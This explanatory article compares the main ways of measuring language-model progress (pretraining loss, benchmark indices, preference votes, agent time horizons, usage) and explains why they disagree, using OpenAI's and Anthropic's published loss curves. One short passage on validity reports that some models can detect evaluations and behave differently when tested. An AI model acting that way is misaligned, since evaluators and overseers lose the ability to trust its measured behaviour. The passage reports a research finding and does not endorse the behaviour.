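# When different measures of language model progress disagree

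## Five kinds of measure and three ways they can disagree

Researchers, companies and governments use five main kinds of measure to track progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They measure how well a model predicts text, how it scores on fixed sets of tasks, how often people prefer its answers to other models' answers, how long a task it can complete, and how much people use it and pay for it. Newer models tend to do better on all five, but for particular models and periods the measures can give opposite results.

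OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3, released within two months of each other in 2025, rank differently on two measures. GPT-4.5 is better by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but clearly worse by a capability index, a single number estimated from scores on many tests. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the two results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both results are correct, because loss and the index apply to a model at different stages of its development.

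### How developers make a model, and where each measure applies

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that, given a passage, it assigns a high probability to the word or part of a word that comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text convincingly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

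The harnessing begins with later training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL). The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to Kaplan, models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. RL is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, because no person has to read each attempt. RL also gave rise to reasoning models, such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that the label covers several changes that arrived within months of each other: heavier use of RL, more computation spent on each answer, and written-out reasoning.

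Finally, someone connects the trained model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Software called a scaffold feeds the results back to the model so that it can carry on for many steps. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent. The same model can succeed or fail at a job depending on the tools, time and number of attempts its scaffold allows.

Pretraining loss is the base model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, on passages kept out of its training. Lower is better, and nothing a developer does after pretraining can change this loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in OpenAI's published loss figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, and concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift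 to reasoning. The same effect is weaker in models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that at equal perplexity, which is loss expressed in another unit, these models' capability index still rose about half as fast as the index of the best open models.

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right under a stated scoring rule. Testers normally run benchmarks on the finished model, with or without tools, so the score reflects both pretraining and everything after it. A capability index is built from benchmark scores, so it reflects both too.

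In a preference ranking, people ask two anonymous models the same question and choose the answer they like better. A statistical method then turns many of these choices into a rating for each model. The voters, too, judge the finished model, and they respond to the tone and layout of its answers as well as to whether they are correct.

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed professionals on software and research tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted the curve to the agents' successes and failures.

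Economic usage covers how many people use a model, what they use it for and what they spend on it. Usage can change while the model stays the same, because it also depends on price, speed, users' habits and deals that put the model inside other companies' software.

### Order, pace and level

Two measures can disagree about order, meaning which model is better. Suppose a firm tests two models on a hundred exam questions. Model A gets 80 right but gives curt answers, while model B gets 74 right and explains them well. The firm then shows its customers pairs of answers, and they choose B's six times in ten. More testing of either kind may not resolve the disagreement, because correctness and customer preference are different things. Measures of GPT-4.5 and o3 disagree in this way.

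Two measures can rank every model identically and still disagree about the pace of progress. Suppose three models are released a year apart. On a test of short problems they score 60%, 80% and 90%, so the yearly gain halves from 20 points to 10. Meanwhile, the longest job they can usually finish grows from ten minutes to forty minutes to four hours, a fourfold increase followed by a sixfold one. Progress is therefore slowing when measured by test scores but speeding up when measured by job length.

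The choice of scale can cause part of such a conflict. If an analyst plots the errors on the same test instead of the successes, the figures are 40%, 20% and 10%, which halve each year and show no slowdown. Applying any increasing function, such as a logarithm, to the scores keeps models in the same order but can change whether a trend looks straight or curved. Few measures of language models have a natural unit that would settle which scale is right. Epoch AI analyses the logarithm of the time horizon because progress is roughly a straight line on that scale, and it sets the scale of its mathematics index by assigning 130 points to one model and 150 to another.

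Measures can disagree about pace for reasons other than scale. Epoch AI examined four measures, using data mostly from 2023 onward. Its own capability index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, rose at a constant rate. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under these restrictions. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

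In 2026, loss diverged from the other measures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early that year than from 2022 through 2025. METR found no corresponding break in Epoch AI's index or in an index of its own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss figures cover only 13 models, so the break may be gentler than it looks. If it is as sharp as METR's fit suggests, a difference of scale cannot explain the divergence, because a smooth change of scale can curve a trend line but cannot put a corner in it.

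The third way measures can disagree is on level, meaning what a model can do in absolute terms. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of self-contained programming problems, but the engineers who maintain a real software project accept only 40% of the changes it submits. Both figures might rise at the same rate from one model to the next and rank all models in the same order, but someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job would still get a different answer from each.

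Time horizons measured at different success rates can show nearly the same pace of progress but very different levels. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days at a 50% success rate and about every 204 days at an 80% success rate, but the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The level depends as much on which people are timed. When METR tried real repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A repair that takes a contractor two hours may take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

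Kwa and colleagues therefore place more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports them. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It did not test whether METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

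### Validity and Goodhart's law

A measure is valid if it tracks what people take it to track. The term comes from psychological and educational testing, where examiners have long asked whether a vocabulary test, for example, measures intelligence or schooling. A measure can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds it inadequate on its own as the basis for a limit on development.

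To test the validity of their time horizon, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is acting. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what an agent can do on messy ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the time horizon is a better guide to how fast agents are improving than to how long a job one can safely hand over. The evidence is limited to tasks that a computer could score, which excludes the messiest real work.

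This restriction affects all three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration. They draw mainly on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence that the acceleration is general, because measures that rest on the same sort of task can share the same bias. Skill in one area is a poor guide to skill in another. The International AI Safety Report found that models that excel in complex settings can still fail at counting objects, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

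A model's behaviour can also make a test less valid. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists among the report's findings that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and act differently in each. A good result is then evidence of how a model behaves when it detects a test, not of how it behaves in real use.

Pressure to improve a measure can make it less valid. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in the economy tended to break down once governments used them as instruments of control. A benchmark score can be written as S = C + E, where C is the part due to the ability of interest and E is the part due to everything else, such as familiarity with the style of the questions. While nobody is trying to raise the score, E may be about the same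 for every model, so differences in S mostly reflect differences in C. Once a higher score brings customers or prestige, developers have reason to raise S in whatever way is easiest. If practising the style of question is easier than improving the underlying ability, S grows faster than C, and the same score no longer indicates the same ability as before.

The law is compatible with real gains made under pressure. For example, RL on programming problems can raise a programming score by making the model better at programming. But the score alone does not show how much of the gain comes from better programming, so testers look for tasks that developers have had no chance to prepare for.

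When a measure is used as a limit, developers have the opposite incentive, to make a strong model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever the letter occurred, so its loss would make it look less capable than it was. Nobody had reason to try this while loss was only a research tool, so the past reliability of loss is limited evidence of how well it would work as a limit.

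### What depends on the choice

Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of frontier models have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide what precautions a model requires. These are capabilities that could cause or enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make weapons. The decisions depend on the level of capability, because the developer must judge whether a model has reached a set threshold. If the measure reads too low, the developer releases a dangerous model without the intended safeguards; if it reads too high, the developer withholds or restricts a useful model for no benefit.

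The way a measure ranks models matters when a developer uses what it learned from one model to decide how to test the next. A developer may be tempted to test a model lightly if it appears weaker than a predecessor that proved safe, and one that relied on loss would have judged o3 weaker than GPT-4.5. For the same reason, a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

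Pace determines how much time there is to prepare. Suppose that a safeguard will take a year to build, and that agents become dangerous in some respect when their time horizon is four times its present length, which is two doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, agents reach that point in fourteen months, after the safeguard is ready. If it doubles every four months, they reach it in eight months and there is no safeguard for the next four.

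## Pretraining loss

Developers can obtain pretraining loss for a new model before any of the other four measures. They can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, and forecast it fairly accurately before pretraining begins. It is also the measure that least resembles anything a user would recognise as a task.

### The formula

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a test text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss is

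L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of each token given those before it. In words, L is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 50% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average is 2.0 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so storing the sentence with this model would take about 2.9 bits per token.

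Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At 1.9 nats the perplexity is 6.7, and the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right token is 15.0%, up from 13.5% at 2.0 nats. Because the loss is logarithmic, confident mistakes raise it sharply. A single token to which the model gave a probability of 0.1% adds about as much to the total as ten tokens at 50%.

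GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token. A model that used only each token's overall frequency would have a loss of about 7.6 nats, or 11 bits. OpenAI's recent models have a loss below 0.8 on the company's own code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose because it is more repetitive.

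### Why developers can forecast loss

Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation. Kaplan led the team that charted this regularity in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), years before the dispute with OpenAI. A widely used version of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

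N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because no reader could predict text perfectly. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.94 nats. Increasing both tenfold, which takes about a hundred times as much computation, lowers the predicted loss to 1.81.

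To forecast a planned model's loss, a developer trains a series of small models in the same way, fits a curve of this kind to their losses and extends it to the planned model's size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among the people who built that model, includes a remark that predictable test loss is one of the two defining characteristics of the GPT approach.

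Pretraining loss falls smoothly partly because it is averaged over a very large number of test tokens. Raising the probability of the right token from 5% to 6% lowers the loss even if the model would still have guessed another token. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that the loss also falls smoothly because a model learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how often they help. Even if the model learned each skill suddenly, the average loss across thousands of skills would still decline gradually. This is one of several proposed explanations.

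The floor, E, is much harder to estimate than the curve, because two curves can pass close to the same measured points and still level off at different losses. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69 nats for their data. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You, 2024) refitted the law to data reconstructed from the same experiments and got 1.82.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that when larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, regulators could track a company's purchases of chips and electricity and predict roughly how large an advance to expect. But this requires predicting the loss and then using it to predict what the model will be able to do, and the second prediction is much less reliable than the first.

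### From loss to abilities

The averaging that makes loss smooth also makes it a poor measure of any one ability. Suppose that one token in every thousand of the test text is the result of a calculation, and that a new model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those places from 1% to 90%. The model is now far better at the calculation, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045 nats. Another model could achieve the same fall with a relative increase of less than half a percent in the probability of every correct token, and no user would notice. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, from Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models, emphasises cases like the first, where a small improvement in loss comes with a disproportionately large change in behaviour.

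In 2022 researchers began to argue over whether large models acquire abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well, and called such abilities emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%, so steady gains in per-token accuracy produce a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer et al. rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was gradual.

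*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) compared models of different sizes at different points in their training. On several tasks, the models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. The threshold remained under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

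Liu, Xie, Li and Ma had reached a different conclusion in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They used simplified text, on which they could train several models to the lowest possible loss. Larger models and models trained for longer did better on later tasks than others with the same loss. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Du and colleagues had trained all their models on the same data with the same method, and under those conditions loss predicted most of the differences in performance. Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the method, as companies do with almost every new model.

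More recent studies have tested whether developers can forecast task scores as they forecast loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and found that a simple law described the scores on several popular benchmarks. Their forecasts were better when they predicted scores directly from computation than when they predicted loss first and then used it to predict scores.

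The best evidence outside such controlled conditions comes from Ivanov, who studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed log-perplexity, the predicted score still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Loss is therefore quite informative about a finished model when one also knows how recent its later training is. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

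### The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

The leading companies rarely disclosed their losses until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's. OpenAI had measured its base models on a fixed sample of internal code held out of their training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI labels the figures log-perplexity, which Raschka explains as nats per token. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the unreleased model.

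Most of that fall happened in 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year along the second, about seven times as fast. That ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

There are reasons to be cautious about the bend. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord has also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at everything else. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three sets of figures correlated strongly,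 which partly eases this last concern.

The bend may also be real but temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, loss fell unusually slowly before 2026 and then caught up. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, well below the recent rate. Later models should show whether the faster pace lasts, since a backlog of delayed improvements would run out.

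Kaplan answered with Anthropic's curve on 4 December. In the figures that 机器之心 lists, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, is at 0.237, so nearly half of the fall since April comes from models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, but less than OpenAI's.

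### Loss and the capability index

Kaplan compared these losses with each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table below gives the figures that 机器之心 reports for seven models. Losses for OpenAI's models are in nats per token on OpenAI's code, and losses for Claude models are in Anthropic's units on Anthropic's data.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
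| GPT-4o | No | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | about 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | No | about 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | about 0.279 | 140.5 |

The base models behind GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026, scores 4.7 points higher than Claude Fable 5. Since the loss barely changed, nearly all of the 22 points very probably came after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. The table can't show how much came from RL itself and how much from the longer reasoning that RL makes worthwhile, because o1 and o3 have both and GPT-4o has neither.

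Pretraining loss cannot reflect the effects of RL or written-out reasoning. It is measured before RL, and the model must give a probability for each token immediately, without writing anything first. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI itself states that written-out reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

GPT-4.5's base model gives the right token a typical probability of 41.6%, against 40.6% for o3's. This small difference compounds, so over a file of a thousand tokens, GPT-4.5's base model assigns the real text a probability about 200 billion times higher. GPT-4.5 also has a lower loss than GPT-4o, the other model in OpenAI's group that does not reason at length, and its index is 10 points higher. Ranking by loss therefore gives the right order for those two models, and the wrong order only for GPT-4.5 against o1 and o3, which had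 been through a kind of later training that GPT-4.5 had not.

The index may undervalue GPT-4.5. In the discussion recorded in *GPT 4.5*, the model's developers say it has more common sense and knowledge and a better grasp of nuance, and tests with a single right answer may give these qualities little weight. Accounting for them could narrow the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, but it would not explain why o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o when the two have almost the same loss.

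Anthropic's models show the same pattern over eight months. The three Sonnets have nearly equal losses, but the index rises by 10.5 points from the first to the last. Most of the rise came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering. The order also reverses slightly among the 2026 models. Claude Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and an AECI of 177.4, while an internal model from August has a lower loss, 0.238, and a lower index, 175.8. A gap of 1.6 points is weak evidence, but it suggests that loss can misorder models even when they come from the same company and the same summer.

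Across larger gaps between models, loss and the index improved together in 2026. From Fable 5 to November's internal model, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and its index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence of a strong foundation, and later training may add a little to it or a great deal.

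On 5 December, METR researchers suggested another reason why the trend in OpenAI's loss bends when the trends in capability indices do not. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they produce while working on a problem. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its usual reports.

### Why losses from different companies are not comparable

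*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their loss curves can be compared. Claude 1 has a published loss of 0.313, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released more than three and a half years later, has one of 0.761, but this does not mean that Claude 1 is the better model.

The most obvious obstacle to comparing models' losses is that they may be measured on different texts. Any model will have a lower loss on code full of standard phrases than on code with few of them. Agreeing on a common text would solve this problem but not others.

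The companies also divide text into tokens differently. If a passage of 1,000 characters becomes 250 tokens for one model and 200 for another, and both assign it the same probability, with a total loss of 250 nats, the first model's loss is 1.0 nats per token and the second's is 1.25, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters gives 0.25 for both. Ivanov made this kind of correction before comparing models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, so without a correction GPT-4o's loss would look too high relative to GPT-4's, and the curve would understate progress between them. The four OpenAI models in the table all use the newer tokenizer, so the change doesn't affect their order.

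A deeper difficulty is that a model trained on a lot of text resembling the test will predict the test well without necessarily being more capable in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they tried to separate improvements in data from improvements in model design. They trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and published designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they judged that loss on a fixed text could not rank the models, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, accepting more noise. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs 3.7 times. If the same holds for the largest models, which they did not test, most progress in pretraining comes from better data, and differences in data are what make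 losses hard to compare.

### The case for loss

Loss is still a useful measure of pretraining, and it has advantages that no test of a finished model can match. A benchmark that separated the best models in 2024 may be useless two years later because the best models all pass it by then. Lorica observes that loss has held up well over a period in which many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss has no maximum score, and each better base model still lowers it.

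Loss has a floor, and Pachocki concedes, in Aubard's account, that nobody knows where it lies for OpenAI's code. How much the latest drop, from 0.761 to 0.732, matters depends on that floor. If the floor were 0.70, the drop would have removed nearly half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the drop would have removed 8%. Loss distinguishes the two models in either case, but it does not show how much lower pretraining can bring it.

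Calculating loss also involves fewer choices than testing an agent. Evaluators don't have to supply tools, decide how many attempts to allow, or pay graders whose judgements may be disputed. Private text also offers some protection against memorisation. Weights & Biases points out that training data drawn from much of the internet often includes benchmark questions or close variants of them. A company's unpublished code is less exposed to this problem, provided the company keeps it out of training.

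Finally, loss is available early, and the proposal to base limits on loss relies heavily on this. According to 机器之心, Pachocki values loss partly because a developer can measure it before RL, which may carry its own risks, and because a sharp fall in loss may be a sign of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

However, the warning is not specific. Pachocki says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That range is an extrapolation, and Aubard reports that Pachocki does not know which abilities would appear there. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked on seeing the chart that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its scale.

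## Benchmark scores and the indices built from them

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most people want to know what the model can do. Benchmarks test this more directly. However, the same percentage score can stand for very different abilities, depending on the test, any errors in it and the testing conditions.

### What a single score hides

A benchmark separates models only while they get some tasks right and others wrong. Once the best models solve nearly everything, the benchmark is saturated, and even a much stronger successor can gain only a point or two. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model of the same name, reports scores at or near the maximum on three benchmarks: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a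 set of unfamiliar puzzle games; and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

There is a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, where a weak model and a hopeless one both score zero on research mathematics. On a multiple-choice test the floor is higher, because random guessing among four options scores 25%. When Epoch AI built its index from WeirdML, it corrected each raw score for guessing and for the highest score attainable:

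corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest attainable score − guessing rate)

Corrected scores below zero count as zero. On a four-option test with no faulty questions, a rise in the raw score from 40% to 55% becomes a rise in the corrected score from 20% to 40%, so the part that guessing can't explain has doubled.

The highest attainable score is often below 100%, because some tasks have a wrong answer in the key or an automatic check that fails correct work. A well-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and runs a set of tests on each repair. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because some tasks in the original were impossible. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark explained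 the slow progress. It audited a subset of tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of the subset had tests that rejected working repairs.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. If no independently written repair could pass the faulty tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the record. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore have come from faults in the benchmark.

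A model can pass even a faulty test if it has already seen the expected answer. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original human fix for at least some tasks. Test material in the training data is called contamination, and it means a correct answer may come from memory. Contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, and nobody can tell from the 80.9% score alone how large either effect was.

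OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Developers can also raise a score without any leak, by training on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that newer models did better than older ones on two popular benchmarks, even after allowing for the computation used in training. The advantage largely disappeared when they first trained all the models on the same relevant material. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, scores make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

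A model's score depends on how long it is allowed to reason, even on a sound test. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a practice paper for an American mathematics competition when it answered directly, and 78% when it was allowed to reason at length.

Software around the model can matter just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds, or "harnesses", for the games. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward, and it scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With this harness, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting, including none.

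ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes both kinds of result. Results from the standard harness show how models compare under identical conditions, and the others show what a model can do with its own developer's tools. OpenAI's 99.9% is of the second kind, so comparing it with a rival's score from the standard harness would reflect differences between the harnesses as well as the models.

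### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index combines many benchmarks, which reduces the influence of any one benchmark's faults. If models have been tested on different benchmarks, a simple average favors those tested only on easy ones. Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates the pupils' ability and the exams' difficulty together.

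Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this theory to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method is the basis of the ECI, which used 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The central formula is

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid, or logistic, function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

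Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and a new model is 5 points more able than the last one. The quantity inside the brackets rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1, which multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72. If the old model scored 50%, its odds were 1 to 1. The new model's odds are 2.72 to 1, so it scores 73%. On an easy benchmark where the old model scored 95%, the odds rise from 19 to 52 and the score rises to 98%. On a hard one where the old model scored 5%, the new one scores 12.5%. The same gain in ability adds 23 percentage points on the well-matched benchmark, 3 on the easy one and 7.5 on the hard one.

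A benchmark with a lower slope can separate a wider range of models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 points of extra ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

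A computer calculates the index by searching for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Nobody decides in advance which benchmarks are hard. Ho and colleagues looked for the single best set of values, but Epoch AI has since switched to Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the hardest to estimate, because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated it.

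The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. In the units that Ho and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI anchors the ECI by setting these two models at 130 and 150.

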